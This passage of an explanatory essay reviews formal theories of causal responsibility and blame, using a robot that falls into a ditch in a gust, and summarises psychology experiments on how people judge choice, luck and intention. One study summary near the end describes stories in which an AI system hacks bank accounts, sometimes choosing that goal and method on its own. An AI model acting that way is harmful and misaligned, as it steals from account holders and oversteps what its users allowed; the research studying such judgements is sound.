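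The formula that Triantafyllou and colleagues use assigns this 0.2 to the surroundings, which gives 0 for later actions and 1 for the surroundings. Measuring the surroundings first would give 0.2 for later actions and 0.8 for the surroundings. Both splits add up to 1, so the split of 45.6 and 54.4 per cent in the sepsis case also depends on the order chosen, as well as on an untestable assumption about how the noise carries over to the alternative treatment.

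They then use Shapley values to divide the agents' part between the AI and the clinician, and in the sepsis case the AI gets the larger share. They divide the patient's part among the later steps according to how much uncertainty each would remove. Knowing what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 would remove almost all of that uncertainty.

In a larger test, the researchers generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. When they measured the effects through the AI and through the clinician separately, the totals were off by as much as 95 per cent, but the Shapley shares always added up correctly. The clinician's share shrank as the researchers increased the clinician's trust in the AI, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

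## From causing the fall to being responsible for it

The robot's choice of the edge route helped cause its fall, but the same choice would have done no harm without the gust. Before blaming anyone, we have to decide whether the gust, which changed the outcome, should also change the blame.

### The same choice on a calm day

Two people steer robots by remote control along the edge route on different days. A gust at the first step pushes one robot into the ditch, and the other crosses in still air. Both drivers knew the gust rate, accepted a 0.36 risk of a fall and could have steered inland. Does the driver whose robot fell deserve more blame?

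Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces it to a conflict between our everyday judgements and the control principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Neither driver controlled the wind, so under this principle both should get the same assessment. But people usually blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped just as the bullet arrived. The encyclopedia also describes two otherwise conscientious people who forget to have their brakes checked and whose brakes then fail, but only one of them has a child in the way.

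There is a strong case for judging the choice alone. If a woman steps on your toes, you stop blaming her when you learn that someone pushed her. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart asked why a criminal should be punished less because the intended harm happened not to occur. Results may also seem important only because we rarely know exactly what other people intended or how careful they were, so we infer it from what happened. At the ditch, we already know that both drivers made the same choice with the same information, so we don't need the results as evidence.

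The law, however, often counts results. In the United States, murder carries a heavier punishment than attempted murder, and tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, treats negligent people differently if their negligence leads to harm. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, argues that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy a person is. The control principle is also hard to limit to results. The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that people don't control the circumstances they face or the influences that formed their character either, and that almost nothing is left to assess once we disregard all of this. Anyone who excuses a driver for the gust but blames the driver for impatience therefore has to explain why the two differ.

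The philosopher Michael Zimmerman separates the scope of responsibility (what someone is responsible for) from its degree (how blameworthy the person is). On his view, one driver is responsible for a fall and the other is not, but they are equally blameworthy. This seems right for the ditch case, because it still matters whether a driver caused the fall, but the wind can't change how much blame the driver deserves.

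The encyclopedia also reports an argument by Matt Talbert that supports this view. Talbert accepts that we may need a theory of causation to work out what people are responsible for, but finds it implausible that we need one to work out how blameworthy they are. When a second gust came just after the fall, the route counted as a cause by itself only if the model had a separate variable for each step. If blame depended on that result, an investigator could make the driver less blameworthy by merging two variables, which would be odd.

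### How much the choice raised the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness using the probabilities before the agent acts. For an action *a* and an alternative *b*:

difference = P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*), or 0 if that is negative

degree of blameworthiness relative to *b* = difference × (N − extra cost of *b*) / N

The extra cost is how much more *b* would have demanded of the agent than *a*, for example in effort, time or danger. It is 0 if *b* would have demanded less. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost matters. If there are several alternatives, the agent's degree is the highest that any of them gives.

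Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include the cost to handle cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, so he did nothing and Tom died. The difference in probability is 1, the highest possible, but few people would blame Bob. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of dying, the formula gives a degree of blame close to 0.

The robot falls with probability 0.36 on the edge route and 0.04 on the inland route, so the degree of blameworthiness before costs is 0.32. The extra cost of the inland route is one detour. If N is 2 detours, the degree drops to 0.32 × (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.16, and if N is 10, it drops to 0.29. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of this reduction is somewhat subjective.

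The formula has no term for how bad the outcome is. The degree is 0.32 whether the robot would land in a puddle or on a sleeping child, unless whoever applies the formula chooses a larger N for the worse harm. Anyone comparing two accidents should therefore report N along with the degree.

The actual weather doesn't appear in the formula either, so the driver whose robot crossed safely also gets 0.32. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside blameworthiness and intention. Their approach therefore fits Zimmerman's distinction, because the formula gives the degree and the causal verdict helps to determine the scope.

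The degree of blameworthiness always applies to one particular outcome. In one of their examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever can't save five of them, but it cuts the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. An agent who doesn't pull it has a degree of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth, before accounting for costs. Similarly, if rain would have soaked the robot on both routes, the driver is not blameworthy for the soaking, even if the chosen route was a bad one.

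### Whose probabilities count

The figure of 0.32 uses the true gust rate, but the robot may have had a different one in its model, or none.

| Probabilities used | Fall on the edge route | Fall on the inland route | Degree before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a model with no wind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a gust rate of 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0025 | 0.095 |
| the true gust rate of 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| the true rate, with a gust certain at step 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

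If we always judged agents by their own beliefs, ignorance would be a complete defence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject that with two examples. A driver who has drunk several bottles of beer may sincerely think an accident unlikely. A doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warnings may sincerely believe that it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading the warnings.

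Chockler and Halpern note in *Responsibility and Blame* that different legal theories have used three states of knowledge: what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed, and what it believes afterwards. For the robot that thought gusts were rare, the first gives 0.095 and the second 0.32. The third gives 0.8, because after the fall we know that a gust came at step 1. But judging the choice by 0.8 means blaming the robot for not knowing the future. That figure is appropriate only if an accurate forecast was available before the robot set off and the robot, or the person sending it, should have checked.

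Deciding what someone should have believed requires a standard of care. Zellentin (2018), in *Outcome Responsibility*, borrows one from the philosophers Tony Honoré and David Miller, who hold people responsible for a gamble if they could have found out about the risks, could be expected to do so, and ought to have considered them before acting. A gust rate of 0.2 beside a ditch seems to be such a risk, especially if a nearby weather station publishes its records. Each fall strengthens the case for holding the engineer responsible. Three falls in five crossings favour the true rate over 0.05 by about 25 to 1, so an engineer who saw that log and left the model unchanged would be negligent.

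A lack of data is a weaker excuse when people know they lack it. Zellentin argues that people who act knowing that they don't understand the risks are deliberately gambling with other people's well-being. For example, an engineer who has never measured the wind at a new site knows that the model's wind figure is a guess.

Arthur Ripstein, whose objection Zellentin discusses, argues that a risk can't be part of someone's agency if it played no part in their deliberation. We can still blame the person for failing in a duty to consider the risk, but not for the route they chose. In the ditch example, if a fall is as bad as five detours, the edge was the better route for a robot that put the gust rate at 0.05. Someone made the mistake earlier, when setting the gust rate, so criticising the choice of route would miss it.

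### Degrees that are not shares

Chockler and Halpern measure something else, which they call the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins by 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each of the six voters has a degree of 1.

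The six degrees add up to 6, so they can't be shares of one victory. The degrees at the ditch can't be shares of one fall either. If the air was calm at step 2, changing either the route or the first gust alone would have prevented the fall, so each has a degree of 1. Someone who hears that the robot was "fully responsible" might conclude that the wind played no part, although the gust has the same degree.

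If a second gust came just after the fall, the degrees depend on the model.

| Model of the fall with two gusts | Edge route | First gust | Second gust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one fall variable | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| a variable for each step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a variable for each step, no odd scenarios | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The last row excludes the scenario in which a gust hits the inland robot at step 2 and fails to push it. Chockler and Halpern allow such exclusions. In the story where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, they likewise reduce Suzy's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2. The total of 1 in that row is a coincidence.

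Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing all the facts. For an agent who doesn't know them, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considers possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But if each thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

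For a robot that knows the gust rate, the edge route is decisive when exactly one gust comes, which has probability 0.32. Two gusts come with probability 0.04, and the route's degree of responsibility is then 1 or 1/2, depending on the model. The degree of blame is therefore 0.36 or 0.34. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives 0.32 because the robot falls on either route when two gusts come, so those cases cancel out.

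A gust can have a degree of responsibility of 1 without being to blame for anything. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which are necessary for a moral judgement.

### When other agents react

The ditch example has one agent making one choice, but many accidents involve several agents who respond to each other. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) suggest replacing Suzy with a car's autopilot, Billy with the human driver who supervises it, and the broken bottle with an injured pedestrian.

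The Halpern-Pearl definition can give counterintuitive results when one agent reacts to another. In an example from *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poisoned wine fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives, so the definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

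To exclude such results, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose two properties:

- Counterfactual eligibility: an action can be part of a cause only if, in the imagined scenario, the agent would have had the same information when choosing it.
- Actual cause-witness minimality: the cause, together with the other actions set in the imagined scenario, must not contain a smaller combination that would also do. (The bodyguard's choice fails this, since changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.)

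They measured how often the Halpern-Pearl definition violates these properties in a card game with two teams of two. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to a maximum, and in each round the team whose two cards have the higher total wins a prize card. They programmed one team with simple rules and examined games that this team did not win, 50 for each maximum from 4 to 8. With a maximum of 6, the team makes 12 plays per game. In at least half of those games, the definition included two or more of the 12 plays in a cause wrongly, judged by the first property. Most of these games had at least 13 causes, and typically four or more violated the second property.

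Correcting the violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a maximum of between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method of calculation. These figures are the combined changes for both teammates in the most affected games, so a typical change would be smaller. Chockler and Halpern's method was the most sensitive to violations of the first property, but correcting violations of the second changed its degrees in only one game out of 250. The experiment can't show that the corrected degrees are right, because the researchers judged correctness by their own two properties. But it does show that two defensible definitions of a cause can lead to very different degrees of responsibility for the same players in the same game.

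Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic also found a perverse incentive in Chockler and Halpern's method. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink early in the evening. If that was the whole plan, the assassin's degree of responsibility for the death is 1. If the assassin would have made a later attempt had they not poisoned the drink, the degree is 1/2, because saving the victim would require changing two actions. The more determined killer therefore appears less responsible. Their alternative doesn't count changes to an agent's own later actions, so both assassins get 1. Any measure for robots should have this feature, or a manufacturer could reduce a robot's responsibility by programming it to repeat its mistakes.

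These calculations require the values of all the noise variables. When those values can't be determined from the record, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw many that fit it and average the resulting degrees. At the ditch, the air was calm at step 2 with probability 0.8, and the route's degree is then 1. If its degree is 1/2 when a second gust comes, its average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9. The researchers warn that if the record contains little information about the noise, the average may not be close to the true degree even with unlimited computing power. Both papers also rely on the Gumbel-max model, which got the effect of the wind backwards when the log recorded results by row.

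### If the wind could do anything

All these measures need either the gust rate or the actual weather. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, do without probabilities. (LTLf is a logic for describing finite sequences of events.) They let the environment follow any strategy that obeys stated rules, and distinguish two forms of responsibility:

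- Active: the agent's strategy guarantees the outcome whatever the environment does, and the outcome was not inevitable.
- Passive: the outcome occurs, but another strategy would have avoided it against the same environment.

In their example, a robot can water a plant in the morning and the afternoon. If the robot never waters it and no rain falls, the plant dies. The robot is passively responsible, because watering would have saved the plant, but not actively responsible, because rain could have saved it too.

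The robot at the ditch is not actively responsible for its fall, because it would have crossed safely in still air. A robot that steered straight into the ditch would be actively responsible. The first robot is passively responsible if no second gust was coming, because the inland route would then have avoided the fall, but not if a second gust was coming on either route. When the record doesn't show whether a second gust was coming, De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility if at least one environment strategy that fits the record would justify it. A strategy with no second gust fits the record, so they would hold the robot passively responsible.

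They regard this as a weak form of responsibility and add a stronger one. An agent's passive responsibility is "inexcusable" if the strategy that would have avoided the outcome is at least as good as the agent's own at avoiding it in every possible environment. The agent then can't use not knowing what the environment would do as an excuse.

Whether the robot has an excuse depends on whether the wind can react to its choice. In this framework, an environment strategy may respond to the agent's moves, as an opponent would. For example, the wind could stay calm if the robot takes the edge and send two gusts if it goes inland. The edge is the safer route against that strategy, so the robot has an excuse. Real wind doesn't react to the robot's route. If the gusts at each time and place are the same whichever route the robot takes, any weather that makes an inland robot fall also makes an edge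 robot fall. Going inland is then never worse for avoiding a fall and sometimes better, so choosing the edge is inexcusable.

But "inexcusable" is too strong a word, because the test considers only whether the robot avoids a fall. The verdict would be the same if gusts came once in a million crossings and the detour took a week. In that case, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give a degree of blameworthiness of about 0.000001, even before accounting for the length of the detour. De Giacomo and colleagues present causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral and legal responsibility. Their approach is most useful when nobody knows the odds of a gust, such as when a robot arrives at a site with no weather records.

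### Who answers for the policy

A robot that follows a fixed rule can't reflect on what it is doing or understand why anyone blames it, so it is not a moral agent. We can calculate a degree of blameworthiness for its choice, but any actual blame has to fall on people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can also help assess their blame, if we apply it to each person's options and information.

Instead of the chosen policy, the designer could have sent the robot inland every time or fitted a sensor that forecasts both gusts. Either way, the robot would fall with probability 0.04, but with the sensor it would make the detour in only 36 per cent of crossings. With N at 2 detours, and leaving aside the price of the sensor, the designer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.16 relative to the first alternative and 0.32 × (2 − 0.36) / 2 = 0.26 relative to the second. The overall degree is the higher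 of the two, so a designer can be more blameworthy than a remote driver who could choose only between the two routes.

The operator could have kept the robot at home, where it would certainly not have fallen. Compared with that, the operator's degree is 0.36, before any adjustment for cancelling the trip. The degree rises to 1 if the operator knew that the robot always takes the edge and had seen an accurate forecast of a gust at step 1. An owner who neither chose the policy nor sent the robot out may have a degree of 0.

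These people can also each bear little or no responsibility for a risk they create together. Suppose the designer assumes that operators will send the robot out only in still air, and the operator assumes that the robot goes inland. Neither route is risky by the designer's probabilities, so the designer's degree is 0. Sending the robot out instead of keeping it home raises the risk from 0 to 0.04 by the operator's probabilities, so the operator's degree is 0.04. But together they sent out a robot with a 0.36 risk of falling.

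Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe the same problem among fishermen who deplete a shared stock. Each expects the others to overfish whatever he does, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness, although as a group they could easily have prevented the collapse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest first assessing the group as if it were a single agent, which gives the designer and the operator a joint degree of blameworthiness of 0.36. They think Chockler and Halpern's definitions could help divide this blame among the members, but leave the details to further research. For the robot at the ditch, a more practical remedy is to state its route and the wind it can handle in the operating manual, so that the operator could no longer reasonably assume it goes inland.

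### What a finding of "wind" excuses

If an investigator reports that the wind caused the fall, but means only that the gust was one cause, the route may have been another. The people involved may still mistake the report for an acquittal.

A stronger finding would be that two gusts came and the robot would have fallen on either route. A better choice would then not have prevented the damage, which is a good argument against making the driver pay for all of it. But the driver didn't know two gusts were coming, and the choice still raised the risk by 0.32.

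The finding is a much better excuse if nobody could have foreseen the gust. Zellentin imagines a woman in a vintage dress waiting at traffic lights, who looks so much like a passing driver's long-lost love that the driver crashes. She took no gamble, because nobody could expect her to consider such an outcome. A tornado in a region that has never had one would be a similar freak accident, but a gust that comes at one step in five is an ordinary risk of the route.

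Foreseeability can also change over time. Zellentin points out that we usually regard a driver who has a seizure and hits a pedestrian as a victim of the seizure. But if the driver had already caused accidents this way, choosing to drive was reckless. Likewise, an operator may have an excuse the first time the wind blows their robot over, but no longer have it by the third time.

Someone who is fully excused from blame may still have to pay for the damage. Zellentin discusses a person who lights a bonfire with all reasonable precautions, only for a strong gust to carry sparks to the neighbour's shed. The person doesn't deserve blame but should apologise and pay for the damage, because otherwise the neighbour would bear the loss. Zellentin, following Honoré and Miller, calls this outcome responsibility. The damage must result from a real exercise of agency, so being part of the causal chain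 isn't enough, but the person doesn't have to be at fault. Strict liability can have the same result in law, since it makes people pay for certain kinds of damage even if they were careful. On this view, if the falling robot broke a farmer's pump, the farmer could ask whoever put the robot on the path to pay for it, even if sending the robot was a reasonable risk.

The duty to pay can shift if someone else made the surroundings unusually dangerous. In Zellentin's example, the neighbour has secretly coated the shed in something so flammable that a tiny spark sets it alight. It may be reasonable to hold the neighbour responsible for the damage. The farmer would be in a similar position if they had removed a windbreak beside the path without telling the operator.

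## How people judge choice and luck

Juries, insurers and robot owners rarely calculate a degree of blameworthiness before they blame someone. Psychologists have tested whether people's intuitions still follow similar reasoning, mostly by showing volunteers short scenes online and asking for ratings from 0 to 100. The volunteers compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but they also draw conclusions about the agent that most formulas for blameworthiness leave out.

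### Clever saves and lucky guesses

A goalkeeper knows that a striker shoots right 80 per cent of the time, but jumps left and saves the shot. A game-show contestant bets that a spinner will stop on a colour with a 20 per cent chance, and it does. Most theories predicted that people would give extra credit for such unexpected actions, but the psychologists Johnson and Rips had found that people gave more credit for choosing the best available option. In *Lucky or clever?*, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues (2018) set out to explain the conflict.

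In their first experiment, 41 people rated goalkeepers and 42 rated contestants. Each action had a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of success, and either worked or failed. Goalkeepers got more credit for unexpected saves, while contestants got less credit for unexpected wins. Both groups gave more blame for a failure when the action had been less likely to succeed. This effect on blame was large, accounting for 47 per cent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The reversal in credit accounted for only 9 per cent.

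Gerstenberg and colleagues explain the ratings with two components:

responsibility = constant + w1 × (change in expected future success) + w2 × pivotality

Pivotality is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, 1 / (k + 1). The change in expected success depends on what observers infer about the person from the action. In the model, an unskilled goalkeeper saves 19 per cent of shots, an average one 58 per cent and a skilled one 81 per cent. The researchers asked 82 new participants what type of person they had just seen. After an unexpected save, participants put the probability of "skilled" at 62 per cent and "unskilled" at 12 per cent. After an unexpected win at the spinner, they put these at 51 and 22 per cent. Given these beliefs, they should expect the goalkeeper to save about 68 per cent of future shots and the contestant to guess right 61 per cent of the time.

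Pan and Schölkopf's division into skill and luck misses this difference. If the baseline picks either side half the time, choosing the 20 per cent option has a skill of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and a success then has a luck of +0.8, for goalkeeper and contestant alike. These values seem right for the spinner. But a goalkeeper may have read the striker's run-up, and the odds in the formula don't include that information. It is reasonable for people to allow for it, and the measure is flawed because it treats the analyst's odds as the agent's.

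The same reasoning applies at the ditch if observers don't know whether a robot has a forecast. A robot that always takes the edge crosses safely with probability 0.64. A robot with an accurate forecast for both steps takes the edge only in calm weather, which also has probability 0.64, so it never falls there. Observers therefore can't tell the two apart from a safe crossing by the edge, but a fall proves that the robot had no such forecast or ignored it. They can then reasonably think less of the robot, unless they already knew that it had no forecast.

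### The other bottle of fertiliser

A third experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues is closer to the problem of moral luck. Its 41 participants judged gardeners who chose between a fertiliser that works 30 per cent of the time and one that works 70 per cent. Participants also learned whether the other fertiliser would have made the gardener's flower grow.

When a gardener chose the weaker fertiliser and failed, participants assigned more blame if the stronger fertiliser would have worked than if it would have failed too. Their opinions of the gardener's skill were similar in both cases. Across all the failures, pivotality (whether the other choice would have changed the outcome) accounted for 45 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in blame, and choosing the weaker fertiliser accounted for 53 per cent.

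Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is the same for both gardeners. Choosing the weaker fertiliser raises the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.7, so the degree is 0.4 before costs, whatever the other bottle would have done. The participants' answers don't show that they reject this, because they were asked how much each gardener was to blame "for the negative outcome". Someone could think the gardeners equally blameworthy and still rate them differently, because they think only one is responsible for a dead flower. To find out whether luck affects the degree of blame itself, researchers would also need to ask how badly each gardener had behaved.

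In the second and third experiments, the full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match) with the average ratings. The correlation was 0.70 when the model used only the change in expected success, and 0.63 when it used only pivotality. A rival model based on whether the agent chose the best option had a correlation of 0.66.

### Replaying the episode

For a fall at step 1, the inland robot's chance of falling is 0.04 if the weather is resampled and 0.2 in the weather that actually occurred. In *That was close!*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2022) tested which kind of comparison people make. In their game, a player takes a red or a blue path and must reach a star within ten steps, while doors on the paths open and close at random. Neither path looks better at the start.

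One group of 50 people predicted, before each of 18 rounds, whether the player would win on a given path. Another 50 watched each round and judged whether the player would have won on the other path. A third group of 50 rated to what extent the player had won or lost because of the path taken. These causal ratings correlated at 0.96 with the judgements about what would have happened, but only at 0.21 with the predictions. People evidently considered what the doors had actually done, as Pearl's three-step calculation requires.

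A simple rule that used only the result and the final positions of the doors did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.90, and its typical error was smaller (12 points rather than 16). But Wu and colleagues fitted that rule to the causal ratings with seven adjustable numbers, whereas they used other people's counterfactual judgements without adjustment. The rule also gave the same rating to three rounds that differed only in when a door had opened, although participants rated them very differently. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against fresh simulation than against shortcuts.

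When both paths would have led to the same result, participants departed from the but-for test by still giving the chosen path some causal weight, and a few always attributed the result to it. This isn't necessarily an error. Suppose the player takes the red path and meets a closed door, and the blue door was closed too. If the model has a separate variable for being stopped at each door, we can hold "stopped at the blue door" at its actual value, "no", and the red path becomes an actual cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition. The same step made the edge route a cause when a second gust came, and the same objection about odd scenarios applies here.

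The game also avoids the difficulty in the ridge example. Participants could see the doors on both paths, as if each lane had a wind gauge, so they didn't have to decide whether a disturbance on one path would also have occurred on the other.

### How much of the weather people keep

Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, propose that people keep only some of the actual noise when they imagine an alternative. They call the degree to which people keep it "stability". Stability is at its maximum in Pearl's method, where every noise variable keeps its value, and at its minimum when people redraw all the noise.

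After the fall at step 1, in one version of the model, a person with stability *s* would imagine the same gust for the inland robot with probability

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0.2

With *s* at 0.5, this is 0.6, and the inland robot falls with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, the average of 0.04 and 0.2. Someone who thinks gusts are equally likely to sweep both rows or to strike each row independently would also get 0.12. An answer between 0.04 and 0.2 can therefore be a sensible response to not knowing how far the gust reached, even if it looks confused. It is an error only if the person knows that the gust would have struck both rows.

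Lucas and Kemp also distinguish two readings of "if the robot had gone inland". In the first, we imagine that someone sent the robot there, so we learn nothing about the wind. In the second, we imagine that we saw it go there, which suggests that a gust was coming if the robot has a forecast. Pearl's method allows only the first reading, but people often use the second. Both are legitimate, so an investigator who asks witnesses such a question should specify which reading they mean.

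*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models of this kind on 47 students, who learned about imperfectly reliable causal links between four hormones in mice. Each student made 56 judgements, including what would have been likely in a particular mouse "if hormone B had been observed to be absent". The model that fitted worst made no use of the facts about the actual mouse. About 70 per cent of the students gave answers closest to one of two models in which people first infer the hidden noise: Lucas and Kemp's, and one in which people then imagine a limited number of changes to that noise. No model captured the full range of answers. The questions concerned only observed changes, so the experiment doesn't show how people reason about imposed ones.

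### Intending to and making a difference

People can hold someone responsible for trying to cause a failure that would have happened anyway. In Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2023), *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*, a character called Red tries to reach a star in time, while another, Blue, can move boxes to help or hinder. In one scene, Blue pushes a box into Red's way even though another box already blocks the star. Participants thought Blue had made little difference, but held Blue very responsible because the intention to hinder was obvious.

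The researchers asked separate groups of 50 people what Blue intended, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue, and how responsible Blue was. They then tested how well the answers to the first two questions predicted the responsibility ratings. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) repeated this with new scenes, including some in which Blue pretends to help. The table gives each model's correlation with the average responsibility ratings.

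| Experiment | Participants, all groups | Scenes | Intention only | Difference only | Both | Individuals best fitted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 200 | 24 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 38 of 50 |
| 2023, second | 200 | 24 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 26 of 50 |
| 2026, first | 200 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 30 of 50 |
| 2026, second | 150 | 24 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 14 of 50 |

The combined model always predicted average judgments best, but in the last experiment most individuals' judgments were closer to a model with only one factor. Averages can therefore make it look as if people weigh both factors when many of them mainly use one.

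People also do not give fixed weights to intention and to making a difference. In the first 2026 experiment, ten more points of perceived intention added 6.9 points of responsibility, and ten more points for the difference the agent was perceived to make added 2.5. In the second, the figures were 3.8 and 5.5. Wu and colleagues suggest that participants were less certain about the more complex scenes and so differed in what they relied on. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention, causation and blameworthiness separately, which is safer for an investigation because a witness who calls a driver "very responsible" may be judging the driver's motives and not the effect of the route.

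The final experiment in the 2026 paper, with 100 people, was about foresight. Half saw Red fail once. The other half first saw an earlier round in which Blue behaved the same way, so Red could have known what to expect. Red's average responsibility rating was 44 without the earlier round and 73 with it, while Blue's fell from 60 to 50. This agrees with Zellentin's view that an excuse weakens when the danger is familiar. But Red's extra responsibility does not excuse Blue, who did the same thing in both cases.

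### A driver and an AI assistant

Unlike these scenes, the simulated commutes in *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) include random disturbances. Fifty people watched 16 commutes in which a human and an AI system share a car and arrive late. The human has information on road closures and the AI has information on congestion, but neither has information on accidents, which appear at random. At some point the AI asks whether to switch drivers or whether it should carry on, and the human decides.

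The model predicts the human's responsibility from two quantities and their product:

- E, how likely the human was to make the other decision, given what the human believed at the time;
- C, the probability that the other decision would have got them there on time.

The human assigns almost no probability to accidents, so an unforeseen accident hardly affects E. But it affects C, because the program simulates the other decision on the real map. In the ditch example, E would depend on the odds the driver estimated before setting off, and C would be 0.8.

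Each pair of commutes differed only in congestion on the route not taken, which determined whether the other decision would have succeeded. Participants rated the human 6.5 points more responsible on average when it would have succeeded, but the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero. The gardener experiment found a much clearer effect, probably because it told participants what the other fertiliser would have done, whereas participants in the commute experiment had to work out a whole alternative journey. If some of them couldn't, their answers reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a belief that the alternative is irrelevant.

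Participants held the human more responsible when the decision was wrong given what the human knew. The full model correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the human, compared with 0.38 for a model that used only driving time. However, the driving-time model best fitted 21 of the 50 individual participants, and the full model best fitted only 3. The driving-time model also did better on the average ratings of the AI, with a correlation of 0.96 compared with 0.64, although those ratings varied little. Driving time is a poor guide to fault, since a driver can spend an hour on the best available route and then encounter an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

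### Equal difference, unequal cause

Two necessary causes count equally under a but-for test, but people judge them differently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies using written stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and varied how much the AI decided for itself. The first study had 50 participants and the others had about 160 each.

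| What the user told the AI | Causal rating of the user | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| to make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 |
| to make money | 51 | 80 |
| neither (the AI chose the goal and the method) | 48 | 78 |

In the first case, participants thought the loss would have been about as unlikely without the user (24 on the scale) as without the AI (22), yet they rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause. Carro and Lagnado attribute this difference to autonomy, since an AI that follows detailed orders seems to have less control over what it does. When they reversed the roles and an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the person as the greater cause.

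Picking the agent with the most control is a reasonable way to decide whom to hold accountable, but it doesn't measure how much the outcome depended on each agent. Another result is harder to defend. The rating of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25 when the story divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, even though the user gave the same instruction with the same result. An accident report that lists a robot's sensor, planner and motors separately might likewise make the operator seem less of a cause of the same accident.

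### Judging the wind itself

Participants in these experiments never compared an agent's choice with a physical push that nobody controls. The experiments with random doors and accidents come closest, but participants rated only the agents. Carro and Lagnado cite earlier research in which people favoured deliberate human actions over natural events when choosing a cause. If that pattern holds, observers would rate a remote driver's choice of the edge as more of a cause than the gust, although each was a but-for cause with probability 0.8. The result is harder to predict for a robot with a fixed policy, since people may not see its choice as deliberate.

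The ditch and the ridge would make good tests. In the ditch case, all participants could watch the same robot take the edge and fall at step 1. Half would then learn that the air was calm afterward, and half that another gust followed. The degree of blameworthiness is 0.32 either way, but the route is a but-for cause only if the air was calm afterward. On the ridge, researchers could tell one group that the gust swept both lanes and another that it struck only the left. The odds of a fall would be the same for both groups, so any difference in how they rated the choice of lane would have to come from their beliefs about what would have happened in the other lane.
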